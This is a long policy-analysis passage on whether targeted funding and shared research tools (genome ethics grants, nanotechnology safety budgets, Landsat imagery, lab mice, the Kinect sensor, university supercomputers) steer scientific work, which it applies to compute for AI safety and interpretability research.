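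Andrews resigned in a dispute over the group's independence. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics in 1996. Andrews accused the genome centre of interfering in the group's budget and in the positions it took. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but said its autonomy had to have some limits. A review that Collins helped commission found the group's mandate too broad for any single body. The remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the group no longer existed. Its successors mainly advised on grants and research priorities.

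Boyer and McEwen, who directed the programme from the 1990s, reply that a grant programme could never make national policy, and that its research did change how geneticists worked. In 1995, for instance, it emerged that most of the DNA for the first complete human sequence would come from one person. The scientists saw no great problem, because they had removed the donor's name. Ethicists objected that someone might still identify the donor, which could also expose relatives to discrimination. Staff and scientists then worked out a procedure for recruiting more donors with proper consent.

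The HapMap project, which compared genetic variation between populations in the early 2000s, is probably the strongest evidence that the programme influenced scientific research. Researchers funded by the programme helped choose which populations to include and how to name them, and insisted on consulting each community before anyone gave samples. This slowed the project and frustrated some of the geneticists, but the scientists accepted the delays.

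The evidence of influence on law and medical practice is more mixed. The cystic fibrosis studies informed a 1997 NIH conference whose recommendations two professional bodies used in their guidelines. Early research on discrimination laid some of the groundwork for the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which Congress did not pass until 2008. Researchers funded by the programme helped persuade geneticists to ask for consent before reusing stored tissue, although Boyer and McEwen concede that attitudes changed largely because it had become so easy to identify people from their DNA. The programme had no major influence on gene patents, which the 1993 law had specifically named, until a centre at Duke University took up the subject after 2004.

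Most of this defence comes from insiders. Boyer and McEwen ran the programme, and Dolan and colleagues work at a centre that it funds. But their best examples are arguments with geneticists who complained at the time, and these are more believable than general claims about a culture of scrutiny. In those examples, ethicists influenced geneticists by working alongside them on a particular project. The programme had much less success when it relied on policymakers to use published research.

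### Nanotechnology safety without a fixed share

Nanotechnology deals with structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres across. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. Materials can become stronger or more reactive at this scale, and the properties that make them useful may also make them toxic. Safety researchers study, for example, whether inhaling tiny particles damages factory workers' lungs.

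The National Nanotechnology Initiative's budget is the total that some 20 departments and agencies report spending on nanotechnology. Its published figures give a rough history of the share that went to safety. The earliest figures come from the initiative's *NNI Budget*, and the most recent from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

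| Period | Category | Amount | Share of the initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2012 | Environmental, health and safety research | Nearly $650 million | At least 3.6% |
| 2016 (budget request) | Environmental, health and safety research | Not given | 7% |
| 2024 | Responsible development | $53.9 million | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | Responsible development | $49.1 million | 2.3% |
| 2026 (budget request) | Responsible development | $15.5 million | 1.1% |

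The 3.6% is slightly too low because it is safety spending since 2005 divided by all spending since 2001. For 2016, the National Nanotechnology Initiative also counted related work in other categories, which brought the total above 10%.

The size of the steep fall after 2016 is uncertain because the category changed. The new category, "responsible development", is broader than safety research, which would make the real fall larger, but agencies may also have moved some safety work into other categories, which would make it smaller. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, first appeared in the initiative's budget when it asked for $15 million for nanotechnology safety in 2011, as 2020 Science's *US government kicks nanotechnology safety research up a gear* (2010) reported. In 2024 it spent $12.4 million on nanotechnology but put only $1.7 million of that under responsible development.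 Since the FDA is a regulator, some of the rest probably went to safety too.

The 2026 request is easier to interpret because it uses the same categories as the 2024 figures. It would cut the whole initiative by 36% and responsible development by 71%. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health spent $10.5 million on nanotechnology in 2024, all of it on responsible development, and would get nothing under the request. Congress doesn't have to follow the request, but responsible development, unlike genome ethics, has no legal minimum for its funding.

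Critics also complained about how the government chose its safety projects. The National Research Council's *Review of Federal Strategy for Nanotechnology-Related Environmental, Health, and Safety Research* (2009) found "serious weaknesses" in the plan for this research. It called for a national strategy that included research to help agencies and others control how people use nanomaterials. The committee took no position on whether products already on sale were dangerous, according to beSpacific, a law and technology news site. Bergeson's *NNCO Responds to NRC Report on Nanotechnology Research Strategy* (2009) reports that the initiative's coordinating office welcomed the recommendations. The initiative published a safety research strategy in 2011. A programme can evidently spend hundreds of millions of dollars on risk research without deciding which risks most need studying.

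### Money, alarm and regulation

The dates suggest that worry about nanotechnology came first, and money and papers followed at about the same time. Gonçalves, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Two Decades of Nanotoxicology*, trace the name "nanotoxicology" to 2004, when scientists already feared that the public might reject the technology. The first experimental studies under that name appeared in 2005, although toxicologists had been studying fine airborne particles since the 1990s. The initiative's cumulative total for safety spending also starts in 2005. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *A bibliometric analysis of research on the risk of engineering nanomaterials*, found that the number of papers on these risks rose steadily from about 2006.

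That is too early for the new money to explain the start of the rise. A scientist who won a grant in 2005 would have needed to hire people, run experiments and get a paper through review, so many of the first papers must have come from work already under way. Carley and Porter (2011), in *Measuring the influence of nanotechnology environmental, health and safety research*, attribute the rise to concern about risks. Grulke et al. (2012) found that in 2006 environmental researchers began to publish more papers than medical researchers on how the body absorbs and gets rid of nanomaterials. They attribute this to the growing number of products on sale.

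The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007, slightly too late to have started the rise. But it required companies to assess the toxicity of their substances, including nanomaterials, which gave laboratories a lasting reason to develop tests.

Money may have mattered more for how far the field grew. Gonçalves and colleagues found that nanotoxicology papers peaked at more than 380 a year around 2014 to 2016, close to the year with the highest American safety share in the table, and then declined until a partial recovery in 2025. American researchers had written 41.9% of the papers that Wang and colleagues counted between 1999 and 2012, so a cut in American funding could noticeably reduce the world total. But Gonçalves and colleagues think the decline came from researchers adopting newer labels such as "nanosafety" and "safety-by-design", which would mean the research itself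 did not decline.

The order of funding and research was clearer in genome ethics. Fears about eugenics were decades old, but most of the research came after Watson promised to fund it.

### How large the nanotechnology safety literature is

Estimates of the size of this literature differ widely. *Potential Environmental and Health Implications from the Scaled-Up Production and Disposal of Nanomaterials Used in Biosensors*, a review of biosensor materials, searched for papers containing "toxicity" and any word beginning with "nano". It found 2,333 from 2012 and 8,071 from 2021. The 2021 figure is about 21 times the peak that Gonçalves and colleagues report, and their count was falling that year.

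*Last Fifteen Years of Nanotechnology Application with Our Contribute* counted 764,279 papers on nanoparticles between 2009 and 2024, or around 50,000 a year. If that figure roughly represents nanotechnology as a whole, the safety share is below 1% by the narrow count and about 16% by the broad one. Gonçalves and colleagues also cite a comparison for 2019, in which papers on development and applications outnumbered those on safety, toxicity or exposure by 2.7 to 1, making the safety group 27% of the total. These percentages are approximate because the searches used different databases, but that alone is unlikely to explain so wide a range.

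Much of the gap probably comes from papers that mention toxicity without studying risk. A chemist who designs a nanoparticle to kill tumour cells, for example, will report its toxicity as a measure of success. The *International Journal of Nanomedicine* had the most papers in the broad search, while *Nanotoxicology* came ninth. Of the 500 search results reviewed for *NanoE-Tox*, a database on the environmental toxicity of nanomaterials, only 224 were usable, so an evaluator who counted them all would have made the field look more than twice its size.

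### How scientists adopt a label

The word "nanotechnology" has the same problem on a larger scale. *Governing Science* (Gläser and Laudel, 2016), a review of research on how funders influence science, describes it as one of several "umbrella terms" with unclear scope. Scientists find such terms useful for raising money for work they can't yet describe precisely, and the terms can suggest a joint effort where none exists. Gläser and Laudel cite a study by Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent, which found that researchers in nanotechnology and two similar fields remained firmly rooted in their original disciplines.

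Relabelling of this kind can be truthful. Suppose a chemist has spent 20 years studying particles suspended in liquids. Many of those particles are less than 100 nanometres across, so the chemist can call them nanoparticles and apply to a nanotechnology programme with the same experiments as before. Agencies can do something similar in their accounts. NASA's recent nanotechnology figures include work by its science directorate that it had not reported in earlier years, so part of its total comes from a change in reporting.

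Researchers have two main ways to check whether projects match their label. They can read the projects, as the Nanotechnology Project's inventory *Environment, Health and Safety Research* did when it separated research specifically about risks from research on applications or basic science that had some bearing on them. They can also follow citations. Carley and Porter started from a carefully checked set of safety papers and examined whether these drew on a shared body of knowledge, and whether other nanotechnology researchers were using the results. Authors who adopt a new label but still cite only their old discipline have probably changed little else about their work. This method can misjudge newcomers, who will also cite what they know at first.

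None of the counts of nanotoxicology papers separates relabelled work from new work, and counts of AI safety papers have the same problem. Interviewers can help by asking scientists what changed in the laboratory after a grant. Gläser and Laudel conclude from interview studies, including their own, that "window dressing" is an important part of how scientists get money, but that funders' priorities also affect the research scientists do. Scientists drift towards applied and mainstream topics with a low risk of failure, partly because they expect reviewers to prefer such topics.

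Some scientists do the reverse and hide a real change of direction. Reviewers tend to favour proposals close to an applicant's earlier work, so a scientist with a new idea may pay for the first experiments out of a grant for something else, a practice known in the interview studies as "bootlegging". Biomedical researchers interviewed by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) also said that their projects often changed direction between grant and publication, through luck or failure as well as by design. Even an honest proposal is therefore poor evidence of what the scientist went on to do.

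Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, groups these responses into four strategies: trying to change the resources around them, looking for money differently, spending it differently, or adapting the content of their research. Only a change in content amounts to steering, but a funder may see much the same application whichever strategy the researcher uses.

Which strategy people choose seems to depend on how short of money they are. Gläser and Laudel describe a 1996 study in which Leydesdorff and Gauthier compared Dutch and Canadian scientists, whose governments had both set up programmes for priority subjects. The Canadians used the programmes as another source of money for their existing research, while the Dutch expanded their work on the chosen subjects. Leydesdorff and Gauthier attributed the Dutch expansion partly to a more closely integrated research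 system and partly to steady basic funding. Scientists who could already pay for their usual work were free to use the new money for something else.

If compute is reserved for AI safety, a university group that can't get enough for its current project has a strong reason to describe that project as safety research. A general facility with short queues would weaken that reason, so a reserved allocation could work better alongside one than on its own. Priorities that are too strong can also harm other fields. By 2014, when Laudel and Weyer studied the Netherlands, universities there had lost their spare money, and national priorities could make fields that weren't on the list disappear.

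### The missing comparison group

The Human Genome Project has no counterpart without an ethics programme, so we can't know how many of the thousands of articles would have appeared anyway, or calculate a figure comparable to the 10% increase estimated for NIH's targeted calls. A single well-documented case can still disprove a sweeping claim. HapMap shows that reserved money can change how scientists work, and the end of the advisory group in 1997 shows that a critic has little protection inside the programme it criticises.

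A before-and-after comparison could mislead even with good counts of papers. Gläser and Laudel describe a Spanish scheme, introduced in 1989, that raised the salaries of academics who published enough articles in international journals. One research group credited the scheme with a large rise in such articles, but another group later found a similar rise among researchers the scheme didn't cover. Nanotoxicology could be similar, since public concern might have produced much of its growth without any special budget.

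Comparing the countries that copied the genome programme might avoid this problem. They started at different times and reserved different percentages of their funding for ethics, so an evaluator could check whether ethics papers increased after each programme began, and whether they increased more where the percentage was larger. But governments probably set up these programmes when interest in the subject was already growing in their countries, which would make the programmes look more effective than they were.

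## Natural experiments on shared tools, materials and data

Studies of shared research tools provide better evidence than studies of the genome and nanotechnology programmes, which had no comparison group. Satellite images, motion sensors, laboratory mice and cell lines each became cheaper or easier to obtain at a known date, while similar resources did not. The scientists who gained access were free to choose what to study, as users of a general public cluster would be.

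Cheaper access may only let researchers do more of what they already do. If it does lead them to change subjects, they may move to many different ones, whereas a funder that wants more safety research needs them to move towards safety.

### How much research easier access adds

Biologists who want to build on an earlier experiment often need the same cells as the original team. They can ask the team, which may be slow to help a rival, or order from a biological resource centre, which checks, stores and distributes living material. *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2010) studies the largest of these centres, the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC). ATCC took over two collections of tumour and immunology material in the early 1980s because their host institutes were short of money, and a third starting in 1994, after the scientist who ran it changed jobs.

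These reasons had nothing to do with how useful the materials were, so the transfers work as a natural experiment. Furman and Stern tracked citations to 108 articles linked to the materials and to 108 control articles from the same journals, most of which they chose with the PubMed algorithm that Myers used. After the transfer, citations to the linked articles rose by between 57% and 135%, depending on the analysis. For an article with six citations a year, that would mean an increase to between nine and 14. Comparing the two groups' total citations would have given a much bigger figure. The ATCC articles had more than three times as many as the controls, partly because their materials were important to begin with.

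The main threat to this result is that scientists may have switched from an equivalent cell line to the ATCC's version, which would raise citations without any additional research. Furman and Stern reduced this risk by choosing specialised materials with few close substitutes.

Scientists could get these materials before the transfer, and no patents restricted them. Much of the ATCC's contribution was probably reliability. A vigorous cell line called HeLa had contaminated dozens of the cell lines in wide use in the 1970s, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research. The ATCC tests what it stores. Citations rose slightly more for articles in less prestigious journals, whose original materials scientists may have had less reason to trust. An AI facility might get a similar benefit from keeping checked copies of models and datasets, even ones that anyone can already download.

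Changes in the price of satellite images offer a more direct test of the effect of cost. NASA's Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth since 1972. From 1985 a private operator ran the programme, charged $4,400 an image and forbade buyers to share. In 1995 the US government took it back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A typical study compared at least two images of each of three places to see what had changed. Those images would have cost at least $26,400 before 1995. Afterwards they would have cost at least $15,000, or nothing if a colleague already had them.

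*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) matched about 24,000 Landsat papers to almost 3,000 blocks of the Earth's surface, each about 115 miles square. Because of clouds and technical faults, some blocks had many good images by 1985 and others had few. Cheaper images should matter more where there are more of them to buy, so the blocks with few images served as the comparison group. After 1995, the number of papers on blocks with many images tripled relative to the others, and the number of highly cited papers rose sixfold. These multiples are large partly because papers were rare, with fewer than one block in 20 having any in an average year.

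The satellites kept taking pictures, so well-photographed blocks might also have gained more new images after 1995, but Nagaraj and colleagues found that this did not explain the result. The effect also remained when they left out China, where science was growing quickly, and when they compared Landsat papers with more than 50,000 other papers in earth and environmental science. A harder problem is that a geographer who could have studied either of two deserts may have picked the one with more images. The comparison would then count that choice twice, as a gain for one desert and a loss for the other. Myers's study of NIH calls may have the same problem.

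In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of altering the genes of laboratory mice, and its licence terms were an obstacle to researchers. The Onco method inserts genes that make the animal prone to cancer or other diseases, and Cre-lox turns genes off in particular tissues. DuPont's licence required scientists to report their progress every year, limited sharing between laboratories and gave the company a claim on revenue from any later product. NIH negotiated free access for academics to Cre-lox mice in 1998 and to Onco mice in 1999. Knock-out mice, which lack a chosen gene, were already easy to get because the University of Utah held the patent but never enforced it.

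*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracked citations to the article that first described each mouse. The sample included 130 articles on Cre-lox and Onco mice, and 2,041 on Knock-out mice and mice with natural mutations, which the agreements did not affect. Annual citations to the first group rose by 30% relative to the second. The effect grew from 22% in the first few years to 43% later, as one would expect if researchers were starting new projects rather than finishing delayed ones.

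Demand for these mice may have already been rising and led to the agreements. Murray and colleagues found no rise in citations before the agreements, but their year-by-year estimates were imprecise, and only 28 of the articles described Cre-lox mice. Scientists may also have switched from Knock-out mice to the newly available ones, which would again exaggerate the total.

### Who the newcomers are

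Lower prices make the most difference to researchers who could not afford the old ones. The growth in Landsat papers after 1995 came mostly from universities ranked between 50th and 200th in the world and from low- and middle-income countries. Many scientists in South America, Africa, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and China published research using Landsat images for the first time.

Nagaraj and colleagues counted a paper as a newcomer's if none of its authors had used Landsat between 1985 and 1995. That definition includes a student at a rich American university who was still at school in 1990 and would have used Landsat at any price. So some of the newcomers came from the usual turnover of scientists over a decade. The comparisons by university rank and national income don't have this problem.

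In the mouse study, Murray and colleagues similarly called an author new if that person had never before been the last author, usually the senior scientist, on a paper citing that mouse. They defined new institutions, key words and journals the same way.

| Change after the agreements | New to the mouse | Already linked to the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | +37.9% | +13.5% |
| Institutions | +26.9% | +12.7% |
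| Key words | +26.0% | −7.5% |
| Journals | +38.1% | +20.1% |

The changes for established authors and old key words were too small to distinguish from zero. However, the evidence on newcomers is somewhat weaker than it appears in the table. When Murray and colleagues allowed citations to the two groups of mice to follow different trends, the immediate gap between new and established authors also became too small to distinguish from zero, but the gap between new and old key words remained.

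A public cluster would probably attract a similar mix of users. If most of them want to apply AI to crops or medical scans, the share of research on safety will fall.

### New places and new subjects

Landsat's newcomers did study different things. Between 1995 and 2005, their papers introduced 3,982 places that nobody had studied with Landsat in the commercial period, while papers with experienced authors introduced 1,965. Newcomers wrote more papers, but after adjusting for that, their papers were still 15% more likely to cover a new place. Outside the United States, newcomers worked an average of 3,196 kilometres from the new places they studied, while experienced users worked an average of 5,799 kilometres from those same places.

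Subjects became more varied too. Nagaraj and colleagues counted the words in each abstract that had not appeared in any Landsat abstract before 1995. Newcomer papers averaged 2.49 such words, compared with 1.73 for papers with an experienced author. Some of these could just be the names of new places, so the researchers checked whether the words indicated real subjects by measuring how closely they were related in meaning. Newcomers' words formed tighter clusters, including one with "snail", "infection" and "schistosomiasis", a disease that freshwater snails spread in parts of China.

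Nagaraj and colleagues describe their findings on places as descriptive rather than causal, because those findings do not use the comparison between well and poorly photographed blocks. The findings on words do not use it either. The mouse study has stronger evidence on this point, because its results on key words come from the same comparison as its citation counts. In the published version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) again conclude that openness led to more diverse research. They also found that openness did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, which could have happened if weaker patents had made inventing them less worthwhile.

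However, both studies measure variety among the users of a tool, which can increase without anyone changing what they study. Suppose a Chinese biologist has spent ten years mapping disease-carrying snails on foot and starts using satellite images in 1997. This adds a subject to Landsat research, but the biologist still studies snails. The key-word measure has the same weakness, because it counts a word as new if it is new to papers citing a given mouse, even if hundreds of papers on other mice have used it. Testing whether access changes what people study requires tracking individual researchers before and after they gain access.

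### A cheap sensor for one kind of research

Microsoft's Kinect makes that possible. This games controller, which tracked players' movements, went on sale in November 2010 for $150. Within a week a Spanish student had written free software that let ordinary computers read its data. Until then, researchers who wanted machines to recognise movement bought 3D cameras for $10,000 to $20,000 or wrote complex code to infer depth from flat images. Neither they nor Microsoft had expected the Kinect to become a research tool.

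Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, followed individual researchers in computer science and electrical engineering from 2007 to 2014. Of these, 12,549 had published on motion sensing before the launch and 9,590 first did so afterwards. Furman and Teodoridis compared each group with researchers who had similar publication records, numbers of co-authors and ranges of subjects but did not work on motion sensing.

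They measured subjects with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. "Camera", "depth" and "gesture" might form one group, which the program then treats as a topic. It gives each abstract a probability of belonging to each topic, and it sorted the whole field into about 50. To measure how far a researcher had moved from one year to the next, Furman and Teodoridis calculated

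movement = (1 / n) × Σ (1 − similarity of old topic and new topic).

The sum covers every pair of one topic from last year and one from this year, and n is the number of topics last year. If a researcher covered one topic last year and covers two this year, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to the old one, the movement is (1 − 0.9) + (1 − 0.2) = 0.9.

| Change relative to similar researchers | Already in motion sensing | Began after the launch | Began after the launch, other work only |
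|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | +9% | +65% | +36% |
| Different topics covered | +5% | +43% | +21% |
| Movement between topics | +7% | +66% | +22% |

The sensor seems to have led people, especially those new to the field, to publish more and explore more topics. But much of the apparent change in direction could come from the increase in publishing, because someone who writes more papers will usually touch more topics, and the movement score adds up across papers. Among researchers who began after the launch, papers and movement rose by almost the same percentage.

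A bigger problem is that Furman and Teodoridis defined the second group as people who published on motion sensing after the Kinect came out. A researcher about to have several productive years was more likely to write such a paper and so end up in the group. That could explain part of the 65%, and also why these people published so much more on unrelated subjects. Matching them to researchers with similar earlier records can't fully solve this, because the productive years came later. The 9% rise among researchers already in the field is smaller but more reliable, since they qualified for their group before the launch.

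Researchers already in the field also changed what they worked on. One told Furman and Teodoridis that research was moving from how to capture motion to how to use the data in robots and artificial intelligence. Because the Kinect did some of the hard work, researchers could spend their time on the next problem. Others applied their methods in other fields, such as malaria diagnosis.

The most useful figures for steering are about entry into the field. Before the launch, about 1% of authors new to the database had a motion-sensing paper in their first year. That share rose by 31% straight after the launch, to roughly 1.3%, and by 2014 it was about 2.5 times its original level, though most new authors still worked on other subjects. These figures have no comparison group, and the later ones are hard to interpret because deep learning was transforming computer vision by then. But the early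 rise is what one would expect if a tool made one subject much easier to study than others.

A $150 sensor replaced both an expensive camera and months of programming, so this case also can't show which saving mattered more. Furman and Teodoridis think it was the programming, because both rich and poorer institutions published more highly cited papers. They concede that the low price may explain some of the effect, especially among outsiders who would never have spent $10,000 to try an idea.

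### Why open access spreads research out

Murray and colleagues explain the spread of subjects with a model in which academics choose their own projects. Suppose a line of research has an obvious practical next step. The scientist working on it wants to take that step with probability α, and otherwise does something more personally interesting. If someone takes the step, it succeeds with probability p. When access is open, a scientist working on another line may hear about the problem and take it up instead, with probability φ. The chance of progress then rises from

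αp to [α + (1 − α)φ] p.

With α = 0.4, p = 0.5 and φ = 0.3, the chance rises from 20% to 29%.

Scientists in the model can move between lines of research in either direction, so each line gains from the others and none is favored. A general AI cluster would have the same effect. It could help a capabilities researcher move into safety, or let a safety researcher try a capabilities idea. To raise safety's share of research, a funder would have to make it easier to move into safety than into capabilities.

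Predicting who will find a use for an open resource is also hard. In the late 1960s, biologists found a heat-loving microbe in a Yellowstone hot spring and deposited it at the ATCC, where nobody saw a practical use for it. More than 15 years later, Kary Mullis used it to develop a fast way of copying DNA and won a Nobel Prize. This is a good argument for keeping a wide range of materials, but a funder with one subject in mind can't rely on such accidents.

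### General-purpose and subject-specific tools

A tool should steer research toward a subject when it is useful mainly for that subject. The Kinect evidence fits this prediction best, since the sensor made motion-sensing research much easier but did little for fields such as chip design. The share of new authors working on motion sensing rose accordingly.

Landsat shows that whether a tool is general depends on which subjects one compares. Landsat papers grew faster than earth and environmental science as a whole, so cheaper satellite images favoured research that uses them. Within that research, subjects became more varied, because the same image can show a glacier, a farm or a spreading city. Free compute should likewise favour research that needs a lot of compute. If capabilities experiments need more compute than safety experiments, a general cluster will tend to favour capabilities research,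 even if its operators treat every applicant alike.

The mice and cell lines are harder to classify. The methods for engineering mice are general, but a mouse prone to one kind of cancer is useful mainly for studying that cancer. Making it freely available should attract researchers to that cancer, but Murray and colleagues did not compare diseases, so their results can't confirm this. Furman and Stern found a rise in citations, but it doesn't show whether the ATCC drew scientists towards the diseases its cell lines came from or just made existing research on those diseases easier.

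Murray and colleagues did find one change of direction, between basic research and research closer to medical use. After the Cre-lox agreement, citations in basic-research journals more than doubled, with no clear change in applied journals. After the Onco agreement, citations in applied journals rose by 57%, with no clear change in basic ones. Each agreement increased the kind of research that the old rules had held back most. Before the agreements, scientists had struggled to get Cre-lox mice at all, so even basic experiments were difficult. They could get Onco mice from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier, but risked a lawsuit if they used them without a licence, especially in applied work.

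This suggests that a facility's terms of use can steer research as much as its equipment does. If a company lets outsiders run a model but not inspect its internals, they can measure its behaviour but can't do most interpretability research. Giving them more compute on the same terms would mainly produce more measurements of behaviour.

### General compute and a facility for interpretability

The following calculation uses invented figures to illustrate what the difference could mean for AI. Suppose safety is 5% of AI research, and each 10% cut in the cost of a project increases research on that project's subject by 5%.

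| Facility | Cut in cost, safety | Cut in cost, other AI research | Growth in safety | Growth in other AI research | New safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General compute, equally useful to everyone | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 5.0% |
| General compute, more useful outside safety | 30% | 60% | 15% | 30% | 4.4% |
| Interpretability facility | 60% | 10% | 30% | 5% | 6.1% |

The interpretability facility adds less research in total than either general cluster but is the only one that raises the safety share. Its row is based on the favorable assumption that the facility helps all safety research equally. If only a third of safety research were on interpretability, and the rest gained no more than other AI research, the safety share would rise only to 5.4%.

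Such a facility might keep large open models running and let researchers read or alter the numbers inside them from their own computers. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States works roughly like this. A student studying how a model represents lies would no longer need many chips or the skill to run a large model across them, but the facility would be of little use for training a more powerful model. Like the Kinect, it would save researchers engineering work as well as money, and with the Kinect the engineering may have been the larger obstacle.

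The chips in such a facility could also train models, but the software people use to access them limits them to interpretability work. A dedicated allocation relies instead on a hard-to-enforce rule about how people use general-purpose machines. A service that only lets people inspect models needs less policing, but it excludes safety projects that involve training, such as teaching a model not to flatter its users.

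Some users would still apply interpretability for purposes other than safety, just as Kinect users took the sensor into archaeology, construction and medical rehabilitation. An engineer might look for parts of a model that do nothing useful and remove them so that it runs on less compute, which is capabilities research. A biologist might use the facility to learn what a model has discovered about proteins. Both projects would count as interpretability in a database of papers, so the facility could appear to have steered more people towards safety than it had.

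## Studies of computing access and what academics publish

A researcher who is short of compute may publish less, or may choose a subject that needs less compute. Free compute would help in either case, but a funder can use it to steer research only if compute affects the choice of subject. Most studies of computing access measure how much researchers publish, not which subjects they choose. Most also compare researchers who have good machines with researchers who don't, and lack a sudden change, like the fall in Landsat prices, that could help show whether the machines caused the difference.

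### University supercomputers

Apon, Ngo and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities on Academic Research Output*, compared American university departments in eight disciplines, using data from the 2005–06 academic year. They treated a department as having a supercomputer if its university had appeared on the Top 500, a list of the world's fastest machines, between 2000 and 2006. For each department they estimated

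efficiency = actual output / greatest output possible with the same inputs.

The inputs were the number of professors and the average entrance-exam scores of new graduate students, and the outputs were papers and doctorates. A department scores 0.6 if it produces 60 papers and 6 doctorates when the best departments could produce 100 and 10 with the same inputs.

Chemistry, civil engineering and physics departments with a supercomputer were more efficient than those without. According to HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015), chemistry departments were twice as efficient and civil engineering departments 35% more efficient. History departments with a supercomputer also had an advantage, but Apon and colleagues suspect that their sample was too small to trust. They found no gain in English, economics or computer science, and economics and computer science departments with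 supercomputers may have been less efficient. We can infer little about AI today from the computer science result, since the data come from years before deep learning took off, when many computer scientists had no use for a supercomputer.

Universities that buy supercomputers usually have more money than those that don't, and more staff who already win grants. Those staff may be the reason for the purchase. A place on the Top 500 also helps a university recruit. Apon and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show causation, although the gap remained when they compared whole universities and counted federal research spending as an input. Comparisons of individual academics have the same problem. Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026), in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, found that American academics who used the first campus computers published four times as much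 as colleagues who didn't, but part of that advantage existed before their universities had a computer.

One way around this is to compare each university with its own past. The University of Arkansas' *Supercomputers Increase Research Competitiveness* reports that an earlier study led by Apon did so and found that universities won more federal grants and published more after investing in supercomputers. The gains faded within about two years if the university stopped investing. But universities tend to buy equipment when they are expanding and stop when budgets are tight, so their budgets, rather than the computers, may explain these changes.

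Wang, Quang Huynh and Tang (2026), in *Powering Innovation*, used a difference-in-differences comparison and again found that universities became more efficient after gaining a computing platform. They attribute this partly to a wider range of research and partly to the platform attracting top researchers. If those researchers came from other universities, those universities lost some of what the platform's host gained. A national facility open to everyone would not produce that part of the effect.

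Evaluations of XSEDE, the main American shared computing programme until ACCESS replaced it in 2022, have often measured something narrower, which is whether the programme was worth its cost. Stewart, Costa and colleagues (2023) applied return on investment to XSEDE. Indiana University, whose staff worked on these evaluations, gives an average return of 1.46 for 2015 to 2019, meaning that XSEDE's services would have cost about $1.46 on the open market for each dollar the programme cost. That is a good reason to share machines, but it doesn't show what researchers would have done without them.

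### What researchers do with more computing time

XSEDE's way of rationing computing time led to a much better test. A committee first judged how much computing each project needed, without considering how much was available. Demand always exceeded supply, so every quarter XSEDE used a formula to cut the recommended amounts. Two projects with the same assessed need could therefore receive different amounts for reasons unrelated to their promise.

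*Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) uses these cuts to study 711 projects. A 10% larger allocation led to 15% more papers. It is surprising that papers grew by a larger percentage than the allocation, but this is possible if a simulation is useless until it is finished. Some of the extra papers could also come from work that researchers would otherwise have done on another machine, though Boudou and McKeon argue that there are few alternatives for running large simulations.

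Larger allocations also led researchers to work on newer and less popular topics, cover more topics per project and, in their most exploratory papers, take up topics they had never studied. Their papers received fewer citations but appeared in equally good journals, which resembles the pivot penalty. Myers and Tham's survey about hypothetical grants had suggested the opposite, but for compute the XSEDE result deserves more weight because it comes from real allocations and published papers.

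This result still concerns scientists who already depended on supercomputers, and it shows them spreading out, much as the newcomers to Landsat did. A funder hoping for more safety research would need to know which subjects gain. The history of the first campus computers is more useful for that because it covers many subjects with very different needs.

Aldighieri and Malpassi assembled records of 2,200 computers installed at 184 American universities, most of them between 1950 and 1970. Academics could rarely use a machine elsewhere, so their access usually began when their own university installed one. Within each university, Aldighieri and Malpassi compared subjects that had relied heavily on calculation in the early 1940s with subjects that had not, before and after the computer arrived. They then compared that difference with the one at universities that did not yet have a computer.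 This controls for anything that raised a university's output in every subject, such as a richer endowment, but not for a decision to hire physicists and buy a computer for them at the same time.

After a computer arrived, publications in calculation-heavy subjects rose by 15% in the physical sciences and 10% in the social sciences, relative to other subjects in the same field. Weather forecasting shows why, since Lewis Fry Richardson published a full method for calculating the weather in 1922, but nobody could do the arithmetic fast enough to use it until 1950.

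In a separate comparison by subject, publications rose by 31% in subjects among the most numerically intensive and by 17% in subjects among the least. If the more numerical subjects had produced 20% of a university's papers and the less numerical ones the rest, the more numerical subjects' share would have risen to about 22%. So general-purpose computing increased research in almost every subject, and increased it most in those that could use the most computing. A general AI cluster might favour capabilities research in the same way.

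### The gap between universities and companies

Concern about AI researchers' access to compute grew after deep learning took off in 2012. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology companies and the top 50 universities had increased their presence since 2012, while other universities had fallen behind. The paper attributed this to unequal access to computing power, which it called the "compute divide".

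*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined the quarter of 650 notable models that had used the most compute for their time. Universities built about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% by the early 2020s. In 2022, companies working alone built 81%. The gap has since widened. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and that Epoch AI identified none from universities.

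Academics have nevertheless kept publishing. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. Of these papers, 4,851 had senior authors at universities and 1,425 had senior authors at companies. The median accepted paper used only four graphics processing units (GPUs). At one conference that releases its rejected papers, they had used slightly less compute on average than the accepted ones, but the two groups' compute use overlapped almost completely.

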